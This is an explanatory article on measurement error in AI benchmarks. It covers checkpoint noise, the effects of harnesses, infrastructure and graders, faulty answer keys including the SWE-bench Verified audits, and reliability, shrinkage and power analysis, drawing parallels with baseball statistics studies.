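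This fluctuation is what Heineman and colleagues mean by noise in the study that linked signal and noise to developers' choices of training data. They evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks, and defined their terms as follows:

- signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation
- noise = standard deviation / average, over the last few checkpoints of one model

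Dividing by the average makes benchmarks with different scales comparable. The signal-to-noise ratio was tested using models trained on 25 different datasets. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that the small models ranked in the same order as models with a billion parameters did. It had a correlation of .79 with the signal-to-noise ratio.

They then tried to improve the ratio by averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when they ranked models by mean score over all 30 benchmarks. On individual benchmarks the gains were mostly smaller, and on a few, accuracy fell slightly.

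Using only some parts of a benchmark also improved predictions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. The 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios predicted the order of the large models 2.6 points better than the whole test did. On another benchmark, AutoBencher, six subtasks beat the full set by 5 points. A longer test is therefore not always better, because the extra questions may hardly separate the models.

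The largest gains came from scoring models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. Small models fail nearly all hard mathematics problems, but some assign higher probability to the correct answers than others do. On one set of such problems, this change in scoring raised decision accuracy from 51%, about chance, to 90%.

Noise in this sense is different from sampling error, which depends on which questions were chosen. All the checkpoints answer the same questions, so the fluctuation in their scores doesn't include sampling error. If every checkpoint solved the same 12 questions on a 20-question benchmark, there would be no noise, but another 20 questions might give a very different score. Wang raises this objection to training curves, the graphs developers use to compare versions of a model. One version may stay ahead of another on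 the same 500 tasks only because of which tasks were chosen.

Comparing two training runs at several checkpoints can reveal a difference that a single comparison misses. Wang reanalyzed a pair of runs on SWE-bench Verified in which one run stayed ahead of the other throughout. Comparing their total scores showed no significant difference, and a paired comparison put the lead at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the paired comparison over five checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the two models were so closely related, most of the error came from randomness in their answers, which averaging reduces.

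### Prompts, harnesses and computers

A score also depends on test conditions that the tester chooses or inherits, which Wang says include prompt format, model settings and the method of extracting the answer. Changing these conditions can raise or lower the score. If they vary from run to run, they act like random error, but if a laboratory always uses the same setup, its results are always off in the same direction. Wang notes that a tester can measure their effect by varying them on purpose.

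The choice of harness can change a model's score by more than the gap between rival models. Terminal-Bench tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. On the data company Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 2.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in a harness called Terminus 2 but 65.8% in Google's own Gemini CLI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% in Terminus 2 and 68.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini leads by almost 8 points when both models use Terminus 2, but Claude leads by about 3 when each uses its own company's harness. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same in Terminus 2 and Gemini CLI, so a tester can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points.

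Even with the same model and harness, the score depends on the computer that runs the benchmark. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest.

Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly moved, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that amount, the extra resources made new solutions possible. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software, which uses up all the memory on a small machine before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed on small and large machines. A stricter limit therefore favors models that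 use few resources over models that use whatever is available.

On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench's developers later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

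Technical trouble can also change which tasks count toward a score. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

### Graders

People often use a language model to grade answers that simple software can't check. Chandra and colleagues decided against this for their physics problems because the grader would have added its own errors. They rewrote the problems so each had a numerical answer that was easy to check and hard to guess.

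However, a rule-based grader can be worse than an AI grader. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench in which a model calculated the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The answer key had √6P/18, which is the same value, but the rule-based grader gave no credit.

Such mistakes do not affect all models equally, since one model may happen to write its formulas in the form the grader accepts. On a sample of 100 PHYBench questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues removed 13 faulty questions and used a language model to grade the rest, Gemini scored 89.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.2%.

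They found an even larger effect on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32.3%. It scored 82.6% when they kept the wording of the problems but used their own grader and reference solutions. They covered only 56 of the 70 problems, but this can't explain the gap. Even if every success behind the published score had been among those 56, the score on them would have been about 40%.

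### Faulty questions and answer keys

Four wrong answers in the key can lower a model's score on our invented benchmark from 60% to 56%. The standard error depends only on the score and the number of questions, so it stays at about 5 points, and the interval is centred on the wrong value. On 10,000 questions with the same share of errors in the key, the interval would be 56 ± 1, and the correct value of 60% would fall far outside it.

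Reruns and resampling do not correct for faulty questions, because the wrong marks are already in the data. Someone has to read the questions to find the errors. Reviewers of MMLU found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors. Heineman and colleagues hoped to find such subjects automatically by looking for low signal-to-noise ratios, and 10 of the 20 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so about seven would be expected there by chance, and the ratio is at best a weak guide.

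As models improve, faults in the questions and answer keys account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. After the final runs of TheoPhysEval, an automated analysis found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer could be right. Chandra and colleagues changed the grading key to accept the conventions the models had chosen. The benchmark has 50 problems, so each right answer marked wrong would have lowered a model's score by 2 points. For a model that gets nearly everything right, a few such faults can lower the score more than all its real mistakes do.

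To look for these faults systematically, Ansari and colleagues had physicists review questions from six benchmarks and decide whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault. On the three benchmarks that draw on published exercises, the physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and found the model at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, they repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method.

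Their best-known result needs more careful interpretation. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists, the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had scored zero on the 86 dropped questions, removing them would by itself have raised the score to 82%. Dropping faulty questions is reasonable, but the reviewers checked only questions the model had failed, so they would have missed any question where a wrong answer matched a wrong key.

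Fixing faulty tasks can also change the ranking. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. Nine of these had depended on outside software that later changed, and eight had given models too few resources for a valid solution. Most of the retested systems scored higher after the fixes, but by different amounts, up to 12.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

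SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the older benchmark's tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. Each task gives a model a description of a bug in a real program, and hidden tests check the repair. Developers soon treated SWE-bench Verified as the standard measure of programming ability.

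OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). Its engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description left out, such as a function named exactly "get_annotation". Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

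The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the 138 tasks were ones a model had already struggled with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

A second fault pushed scores up. The tasks come from public programs that developers also use as training data, and OpenAI got models from three companies to recite details of the official solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible from the description alone. If leaked knowledge explains all 31, it added about 6 points to the model's score. A score of 80.9% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points with or without these faults.

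OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the advice. Some tests were too strict, and others were so loose that incomplete repairs could pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

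The two audits took a great deal of expert time, and few buyers of AI models could repeat them. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboard publishers should supply the evidence: audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

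## Reliability and the sample size at which a score stabilizes

A standard error of 4.9 points is small if the models on a leaderboard range from 20% to 90%, and large if they all score between 78% and 82%. Reliability compares the error with the real differences between the models. Testers can also use it to calculate how long a test must be before its scores reflect ability more than luck. Baseball writers say a statistic "stabilizes" at that point. This idea is often quoted and often misread in sabermetrics, and some of the misreading began in the original studies.

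### Splitting a test in two

To measure reliability from a single test, a tester can score each model separately on the odd-numbered and the even-numbered questions and correlate the two sets of scores. This is split-half correlation. The result describes a test of half the length, because each set of scores used only half the questions. Spearman and Brown's formula of 1910 converts it to another length. If a test has reliability r, a test K times as long has:

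reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The formula works because true variance grows faster than error variance as a test gets longer. Doubling a test's length doubles the real gap between two models in number of right answers, so the true variance quadruples. Lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel, so the error variance only doubles. If the original test has equal true and error variance, its reliability is .50. The doubled test then has four parts true variance to two parts error variance, so its reliability is 4/6, or .67.

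Baseball provides a check on the formula. In Pizza Cutter's 2007 study, two sets of 300 plate appearances had a correlation of .844 for strikeout rate. The formula predicts a correlation of .915 for sets of 600, and the study found .907 for sets of 650.

The same reasoning gives a simpler formula. Let c be the error variance of a single question divided by the variance of true scores. Then:

reliability at n questions = n / (n + c)

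The regression constant c is the number of questions at which reliability is .50. If a test of n questions has reliability r, then c = n(1 − r)/r, and reaching any other reliability R takes cR/(1 − R) questions. A reliability of .70 takes 2.33 times c, and .90 takes 9 times c.

### Every split at once

Odd against even is only one way to divide a test, and another division would give a slightly different answer. Cronbach's alpha is the average over all possible divisions, after the Spearman-Brown formula has converted each one to full length. Nobody has to carry out the divisions, because the same number comes from:

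alpha = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of total scores)

K is the number of questions, and a model's total score is its number of right answers. The variance of the total score is the sum of a K-by-K grid, with each question's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of questions in the other cells. Luck on one question is independent of luck on another, so the covariances come only from real differences between models. Subtracting the question variances from the total variance leaves the sum of the covariances. These fill only K² − K of the K² cells, but true variance, the variance from real differences, is also present on the diagonal, so we multiply the sum by K/(K − 1) to account for it.

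A 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson gives two formulas for answers marked right or wrong, KR-20 and KR-21, named after their numbers in the paper. KR-20 is alpha with p(1 − p) as the variance of each question, where p is the share of models that got it right. KR-21 also assumes that all questions are equally hard. It needs only the mean and variance of the scores, so an outsider can calculate it from a published leaderboard.

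Alpha treats anything that makes scores on different questions correlate as true score. If ten questions share a template, a model's luck with that template counts as ability. Truong and Koyejo give the extreme case of a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which would have very high internal consistency and almost no validity.

### The baseball studies

In the 2007 study, which Carleton wrote under the name Pizza Cutter, he made his odd-even splits over two-year windows because a single season is too short to provide two sets of 650 plate appearances. To decide which batters to include, he looked for the point where the correlation reached .70, a common standard in social science. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of the values that language models express, credits the standard to the psychometrician Jum Nunnally.

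Carleton ran the analysis in two ways. When he included every batter with at least a given number of plate appearances, strikeout rate passed a reliability of .70 at fewer than 40. That figure is misleading, because the group with "at least 40" also contains regulars with 600. When he gave every batter exactly the same number, strikeout rate needed 150 plate appearances to reach .70, walk rate 200, home run rate 300 and on-base percentage 500. Batting average had reached only .586 at 650, and he guessed that it would need about 1,000. The formula gives a similar estimate, since .586 at 650 implies a c of 459 and therefore .70 at about 1,070.

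Derek Carty repeated the study for Baseball Prospectus in 2011 with eleven seasons of data. He assigned plate appearances to the two groups at random, because alternating them can put the same ballparks and opponents in both. He also measured the correlation at about 15 sample sizes, used each measurement to estimate the sample size at which the correlation would reach .50, and averaged the estimates. He found that strikeout rate stabilized at 100 plate appearances, walk rate at 168, and batting average on balls in play at 1,126 balls in play.

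In 2012 Carleton returned to the question with 311 batters. This time he used KR-21 and kept his threshold of .70. In the new results, which writers have quoted ever since, strikeout rate stabilized at 60 plate appearances and batting average at 910 at-bats.

### Why .70 means 70% signal

Carleton chose .70 because its square is .49, reasoning that a correlation above .70 means more than half the variance is stable. In Baseball Prospectus, he warned that a batter's performance at the stabilization point is "still 50% noise". Carty chose .50 as the point where signal and noise are equal, which contradicts Carleton's placement of the halfway point.

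The correlation between two equal samples is the reliability, because their covariance is the variance of the true scores, and the correlation divides that by the observed variance. The correlation is already a share of variance, so there is no reason to square it. A correlation of .70 means that 70% of the observed variance is signal, and Carty's .50 is the point at which signal and noise contribute equally.

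The .49 is the share of the variance in the second sample that we can predict from the first. The first sample captures only 70% of the differences in talent, and talent accounts for only 70% of the differences in the second sample, so we can predict 70% of 70%, or 49%.

Carleton and Carty had cleared up much of this in the comments under Carty's article. Carty first described his threshold as an r-squared of .50. Carleton pointed out that his own was a correlation of .70, at which an estimate of talent should give 70% of the weight to the player's record. Carty agreed, and confirmed that his own threshold was a correlation of .50. Yet Carleton repeated the 50% figure for noise in an article a year later, and in 2017 he still described a correlation of .70 as accounting for half the variance.

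Reliability cutoffs of .50 and .70 are two points on the same curve. Carleton himself wrote in Baseball Prospectus (2017) that there is "nothing magical about .70". Pemstein and Dolinar go further, saying that no statistic becomes stable at a single point, since every extra plate appearance adds a little reliability.

### A sample cut in half

Carleton's 2012 list has a second problem. According to Pemstein and Dolinar, he halved the number of plate appearances at which the formula gave .70. For strikeout rate, the formula reached .70 at 120 plate appearances, but he published 60.

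Carleton defended the step in a comment on their article. He wrote that Cronbach's alpha takes 300 observations and compares two halves of 150 in every possible way, so a high value shows that a sample of 150 is consistent. But alpha includes the Spearman-Brown correction and therefore describes all 300 observations, as Pemstein and Dolinar explain in their mathematical supplement. Carleton would be right if alpha were the average correlation between the halves. KR-21 also includes the correction and describes the whole sample. If reliability is .70 at 120 plate appearances, the Spearman-Brown formula gives .54 at 60.

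This changes how Carleton's warning about consecutive blocks of 60 plate appearances should be read. He expected a correlation of .70 between the blocks, found about .50, and concluded that a player's circumstances mattered as much as talent. But he should have expected .54, so circumstances have a drop of only about .04 to explain, and even that may come from the difference between the two groups of batters.

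Carleton's own later results support this. For the 2017 article, he took all the seasons from 2012 to 2016 in which a batter had at least 480 plate appearances and divided each into eight blocks of 60. The first block had a correlation of between .48 and .52 with every later block, which he called "a bit of a surprise". If batters changed much during a season, the first block should have correlated more strongly with the second than with the eighth.

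Carleton found that consecutive blocks need slightly over 150 plate appearances to reach .70. If the correlation is .50 at 60 plate appearances, c is 60, and n/(n + 60) reaches .70 at 140. The formula comes close to his result without allowing for changing circumstances. Someone who wants to predict a batter's next 60 plate appearances from his last 60 should still trust them much less than the famous list suggests.

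Carty's figures may have the opposite fault. He describes splitting 100 plate appearances into two groups of 50, but doesn't say whether his results refer to the 100 or the 50. Later estimates suggest he counted both groups. *For hitters, cold streaks run colder than hot streaks run hot* (2023), a post on a baseball statistics blog, puts c at 53 for strikeout rate, 107 for walk rate and 427 for batting average on balls in play. Halving Carty's figures gives 50, 84 and 563, which are all closer to these estimates than his original figures are.

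With the sample lengths put right, the studies of strikeout rate largely agree:

| Study | Published figure | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza Cutter, 2007 | .70 at 150 PA | 64 |
| Carty, 2011 | .50 at 100 PA, probably counting both halves | 50 |
| Carleton, 2012 | .70 at 60 PA, after halving 120 | 51 |
| Carleton, consecutive blocks | .50 at 60 PA | 60 |
| *For hitters, cold streaks run colder than hot streaks run hot* | .50 at 53 PA | 53 |

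### How people misuse stabilization points

The most common mistake is to treat the threshold as a guarantee of future performance. For example, a batter changes his swing and strikes out less in April, and by May a writer announces that his strikeout rate has stabilized and the improvement is real. Carleton's 2017 article opens with a fill-in-the-blanks parody of such pieces. He points out that they are nearly always about players whose numbers have changed noticeably, and those are the players most likely to have been lucky. In 2021 he wrote a piece titled *Please Stop Talking About Statistical “Stabilization”*.

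Carty lists other mistakes in Baseball Prospectus. One writer told readers that a statistic past its threshold could be taken "at close to face value", but at Carty's threshold half the variation is still luck. Others treated the threshold as a sharp cutoff, although 99 plate appearances contain almost as much information as 100. Some ignored a player's earlier record once he had enough plate appearances in the new season, although older results are still informative and should just get less weight.

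The thresholds also depend on which players are in the study. *Tractable Algorithms for Changepoint Detection in Player Performance Metrics* (Glazer, 2025) defines stabilization as the point where the typical error in a player's figure equals the standard deviation of true talent across players. The error variance and talent variance are equal at that point, so this threshold is c. Glazer's threshold for strikeout rate is 67, not far from the others. For batting average it is 732 at-bats, compared with 435 in the 2023 blog post and the c of 780 implied by Carleton's 910 once that figure is doubled.

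The choice of players probably explains part of the difference. The blog post included anyone with at least 300 at-bats in a season, while Glazer required more than 486 plate appearances and Carleton required at least 2,000 at-bats in his data. Teams give the most playing time to good hitters, so a stricter minimum leaves players who are more similar in ability. This effect, called range restriction, lowers reliability even though the luck in each at-bat stays the same.

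### How long should the invented benchmark be?

On the 100 questions of the invented benchmark, real differences between models account for 40 of the 64 squared percentage points of observed variance, so its reliability is .625, the same as the discrimination calculated earlier. In proportions instead of percentages, the true variance is 0.0040 and the error variance of a single question is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so c is 0.24 / 0.0040, or 60 questions.

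The benchmark's c of 60 happens to equal the c for strikeout rate in consecutive blocks. The benchmark would need 140 questions, 40 more than it has, to reach a reliability of .70.

Now suppose a tester gives the same 100 questions to a group of close rivals. They average 80%, and the standard deviation of their true scores is only 2 points. The true variance is 0.0004 and the chance variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.0016. Reliability is 0.0004 / 0.0020, or .20, and c is 0.16 / 0.0004, or 400 questions. Reaching .70 would take about 930 questions. The chance error is slightly smaller than before, but the models are so close together that chance hides most of the differences between them.

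The last column of the table makes a reliability such as .20 easier to interpret by showing how often the test would put two randomly chosen models from the group in the right order. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. If ability and error are both normally distributed, the test's share of correct orderings is 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π.

| Reliability | Questions, mixed group (c = 60) | Questions, close rivals (c = 400) | Random pairs in the right order |
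|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 15 | 100 | 65% |
| .50 | 60 | 400 | 75% |
| .70 | 140 | 933 | 82% |
| .80 | 240 | 1,600 | 85% |
| .90 | 540 | 3,600 | 90% |

Reliability is therefore a property of a test and a group of models together, so no single value in a benchmark's documentation can hold for every group. Keeping obsolete models on a leaderboard can raise its reliability. If a leaderboard lists ten of the close rivals at around 80% and ten old models at around 40%, the gap between the two groups adds 400 squared points to the true variance. Reliability over all twenty models rises to .95, but it is still .20 among the ten models that anyone would consider buying.

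A score's reliability depends on the sample used to calculate it. Pemstein and Dolinar used only the baseball seasons from 2009 to 2014, because adding the early 2000s, when teams scored more runs, would have made players look more different than they were. They recommend calculating reliability on a sample that matches the intended use. Truong and Koyejo describe how a benchmark could have an alpha of .92 overall but a reliability below .80 among the best models, because all the questions are too easy for them.

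The estimate of c is rough when there are few models. With 20 models, an observed variance of 64 squared points has a 95% confidence interval from about 37 to 137. Subtracting the chance variance of 24 leaves a true variance between about 13 and 113, so reliability could be from .35 to .82 and c from about 20 to 185. Baseball analysts have hundreds of batters each year, so their estimates are steadier. The blog post's c for strikeout rate was 49 in 2016 and 53 in 2023, from two sets of seasons that did not overlap.

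### When every model answers the same questions

KR-21 assumes that all items are equally difficult. This does no harm in baseball, where the 37th plate appearance is on average no harder than the 38th, but on a benchmark, nearly every model may solve question 37 while almost none solve question 38.

For the invented benchmark, KR-21 gives:

100/99 × (1 − 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 64) = 0.63

The 64 is now the variance in the number of right answers. KR-20 replaces 0.6 × 0.4 with the average of p(1 − p) over the real questions. Suppose the share of models that solve a question varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 0.04. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.24 − 0.04, or 0.20, and KR-20 gives:

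100/99 × (1 − 100 × 0.20 / 64) = 0.69

The two results differ because KR-21 counts the luck of drawing easy or hard questions as noise in the ranking, while KR-20 leaves it out because all the models share it. By KR-20, c is 44, and the benchmark reaches a reliability of .70 at 103 questions instead of 140, so it is already almost long enough to rank models.

Shared luck does matter to someone who wants to know whether a model can really solve 60% of such problems. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, keeps the two uses apart. It splits the variance of individual marks into parts for the models, the questions, and the way particular questions suit particular models, which here also includes leftover randomness. With n questions, the error is:

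- for ranking: model-by-question variance / n
- for absolute level: (question variance + model-by-question variance) / n

The invented benchmark has a true variance of about 44 squared percentage points, a model-by-question error of about 20, and about 4 from the difficulty of the questions. A leaderboard needs only the reliability of the ranking (the generalizability coefficient), which is 44 / (44 + 20), or .69. A regulator who requires a score of at least 70%, whatever other models achieve, needs the reliability of the absolute level (the index of dependability), which is 44 / (44 + 20 + 4), or .65. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) reports both coefficients for software that grades essays.

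Generalizability theory can include other sources of error, such as graders, prompts and harnesses, each with its own variance. Testers first estimate the variances in a generalizability study, then use them in a decision study to calculate the reliability of untried designs. They can use the result to decide whether to spend money on more questions or more graders. They also have to decide what they are measuring. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) measures the material being rated and treats the language models as the source of error, which reverses their roles on a leaderboard.

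### Reliability in recent AI studies

The formula n/(n + c) approaches 1 as the test gets longer. Anand shows that this isn't so when a single AI model grades the answers. A grader may consistently favour the style of some models over others, and extra questions only measure that preference more precisely. With one grader and unlimited questions, reliability approaches:

variance between systems / (variance between systems + system-by-grader variance)

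Anand estimated these variances from 350,000 judgments in which nine AI graders scored systems' answers from 0 to 5. Each system was a model with a particular prompt setup. With one grader and 30 questions, reliability was .46 on MT-Bench, .54 on AlpacaEval 2 and .74 on Arena-Hard. With one grader and unlimited questions, it could reach only .60, .71 and .79, all below the .80 that Anand takes as the conventional standard. On AlpacaEval 2, one grader needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two graders with 30. Reaching .80 on MT-Bench with 30 questions required 25 graders.

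These figures depend heavily on the choice of graders. Anand's graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models as graders, every ceiling rose above .80 except MT-Bench's, which was .798. Having graders pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one helped even more, raising the ceiling to .986, so one grader was enough. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so each pair has to be shown in both orders.

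Different benchmarks can also disagree about which model is better. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested no more than six models on several safety benchmarks, each in several harnesses, and calculated a reliability coefficient of .25 for ranking the models on the combined results. Nearly 59% of the random variance came from models doing well on one safety benchmark and badly on another. The projected coefficient with 8 harnesses and 12 benchmarks is still only .51. With so few models, the estimate is very uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0 to .88), but it gives little support for ranking models by a single safety score.

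At the other extreme, *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, reports a coefficient of .949. Its developers can generate new questions automatically, so they tested eight models on 20 fresh sets, which is a stronger design than rerunning one set. But the coefficient is calculated across combinations of models and test conditions, so differences between easy and hard conditions may count as signal too. The high coefficient therefore doesn't show that the benchmark could separate two similar models.

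Many developers report a weaker measure of reliability, the spread of scores when they rerun the same questions with different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices). *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which tests models that interpret video, reports a standard deviation below half a point across three seeds. It warns against using this figure to compare models, because the questions are the same in every run.

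On short tests, the choice of random seed can make a large difference to a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a model's score could vary by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. One more right answer adds 3.3 points, and many of the models scored around 30%, so their order changed easily. Developers often average several attempts to reduce this variation, but substantial variation can remain. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one small model's average score over eight attempts at the same 30 problems was 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9 with three different seeds.

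If those 30 problems had the c of our mixed group, their reliability would be 30 / 90, or .33. For the close rivals, it would be .07. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions, so its reliability would be .97 even for the close rivals, and systematic error matters much more there than random error.

### Reliability compared with power analysis

AI researchers who worry about chance usually turn to significance tests. A significance test asks whether luck could easily explain the gap between two particular models. Power analysis works out in advance how many questions it would take to detect a gap of a given size. For a gap d, the usual formula is:

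n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here v is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a single question. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. If v is about as large as p(1 − p), as Wang found for typical pairs of models, detecting a 2-point gap between two of our close rivals takes 0.16 × 7.84 / 0.02², or about 3,100 questions. That is more than three times the 930 needed for a reliability of .70, so a test can put most pairs in the right order with too few questions to confirm the order of any particular pair.

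The two methods can also rank benchmarks differently. Anand built a fourth set of questions by keeping those on which systems' scores varied most. With 30 questions and one grader, two systems had to differ by 1.24 points out of 5 to be distinguishable on the new set, compared with 0.58 on AlpacaEval 2. The new set was about half as precise by this measure, but its reliability was higher (.70 against .54) because the systems' scores on it were much further apart.

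Anand prefers to report the smallest detectable difference, since it doesn't depend on the variance between systems. The estimate of that variance comes from only a few dozen systems, while the estimate of error comes from thousands of judgments. In Anand's data, the detectable difference was uncertain by about 7% either way, and the variance between systems by over 100%. The detectable difference is also easy to compare with published claims. Among 60 improvements that Anand collected from papers, the median was 0.28 points, well below what any of the four sets could detect with 30 questions and one grader.

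Reliability also can't distinguish a poor test from a real tie. If ten models are equally good, reliability is zero whether the test has 30 questions or 30,000. Telling the two cases apart requires the standard error. With 30 questions and scores near 30%, the standard error is 8.4 points, so the AIME can't establish a tie or a small lead. By the formula above, detecting a 5-point gap at that level would take about 660 problems, which is 22 years of the AIME at 30 new problems a year.

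## Regression to the mean and leaderboard winners

On the invented benchmark, real differences between models account for 62.5% of the variance in scores. The top model scored 15 points above the average of 60%, so the best estimate of its true score keeps 62.5% of that lead, which gives 69.4%. Baseball analysts call this correction regression toward the mean, and statisticians call it shrinkage. It makes estimates more accurate on average, but the analyst has to choose which average to shrink toward, and a new AI model may have little in common with the older ones on a leaderboard.

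### The shrinkage formula

Before a model takes a test, a tester may know only what group it comes from. Suppose true scores in the group follow a bell curve, called the prior, with mean M and variance T. Let V be the variance of the mark on a single question, so that a score on n questions has a variance of V/n due to chance.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed score at each possible true score t. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and this one peaks where the following sum is smallest:

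(t − observed)² / (V/n) + (t − M)² / T

The first term grows as t moves away from the test result, and the second as t moves away from the group mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

t = (n/V × observed + 1/T × M) / (n/V + 1/T)

Multiplying top and bottom by V, and writing c for V/T, gives the usual form:

estimated true score = (n × observed + c × group mean) / (n + c)

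This c is the regression constant again. The formula treats the model as if it had answered c extra questions at the group's average rate. For the winner of the invented benchmark, with c at 60, the estimate is:

(100 × 75 + 60 × 60) / (100 + 60) = 69.4%

The estimate has a standard error of √(V / (n + c)), or 3.9 points, so the winner's true score probably lies between 62% and 77%. There is about a 7% chance that it is above 75%.

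The analyst can estimate M, V and T from the scores themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The estimate of M is the average score, 60%, and V and T are the variances that gave the benchmark's c of 60. If some players have larger samples than others, each player's squared distance from the mean, minus his own chance variance, is a rough estimate of T. The analyst averages these estimates, giving more weight to larger samples. The best weights depend on T, so the analyst starts with a guess for T and repeats the calculation until the estimate barely changes.

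With only 20 models, T is uncertain, so the invented benchmark's reliability could be anywhere from .35 to .82. That would put the winner's estimate between 65% and 72%, still below 75%.

### Eighteen batters in 1970

The derivation assumes that true scores follow a bell curve. In 1961, James and Stein proved that shrinkage doesn't need this assumption to reduce the total error. When estimating at least three quantities from normally distributed measurements, shrinking all the estimates toward a fixed guess lowers the expected sum of squared errors, whatever the true values are. Shrinking toward the average of the measurements requires at least four quantities. Few statisticians used the result at first. John Tukey told a meeting in 1972 that it would save no more than 10% in practice.

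In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, predicting their batting averages for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because an extreme player should make shrinkage look worse.

They first converted the batting averages to a scale on which chance gives each player's score a variance of 1. Stein's method then moves each score a fraction (k − 3)/S of the way to the group average, where k is the number of players and S is the sum of the scores' squared distances from that average. If all 18 players were equally good, S would be about 17. It was 19, so luck could explain nearly all the spread, and the method moved every score 79% of the way to the average.

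The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01. Measured in ordinary batting averages, the typical error fell from .065 to .035. Predicting the group's average of .265 for all 18 players would have done almost as well, with a typical error of .037. Most of the gain therefore came from discounting the early averages, and the weight left on each player's own record added little. Moving 79% of the way toward the group average after 45 at-bats implies a c of 170. Later estimates of c for batting average range from 435 to 780, which would mean even more shrinkage.

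Clemente was batting .400, and the method predicted .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken forecast was slightly further off than his raw average. Shrinkage was also less accurate than the raw average for two other players, and more accurate for the remaining 15. Stein's result guarantees a lower expected total squared error, but the expected error can rise for a player whose true average is far from the others'. With 18 players, Efron and Morris calculate that it could be as much as 4.6 times that of his raw average.

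Efron and Morris suggest limiting how far shrinkage can move any score. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, the forecast for Clemente was .351, very close to the truth. But the cap hurt the forecast for Thurman Munson, who was batting .178 and went on to hit .316. Full shrinkage put him at .244, and capped shrinkage at only .218. Over all 18 players, this cap lost some of the accuracy gained from shrinkage, while a looser one did slightly better than no cap. Nobody could tell from the early averages alone that Clemente was the exception and Munson was not. Efron and Morris knew about Clemente from his earlier seasons.

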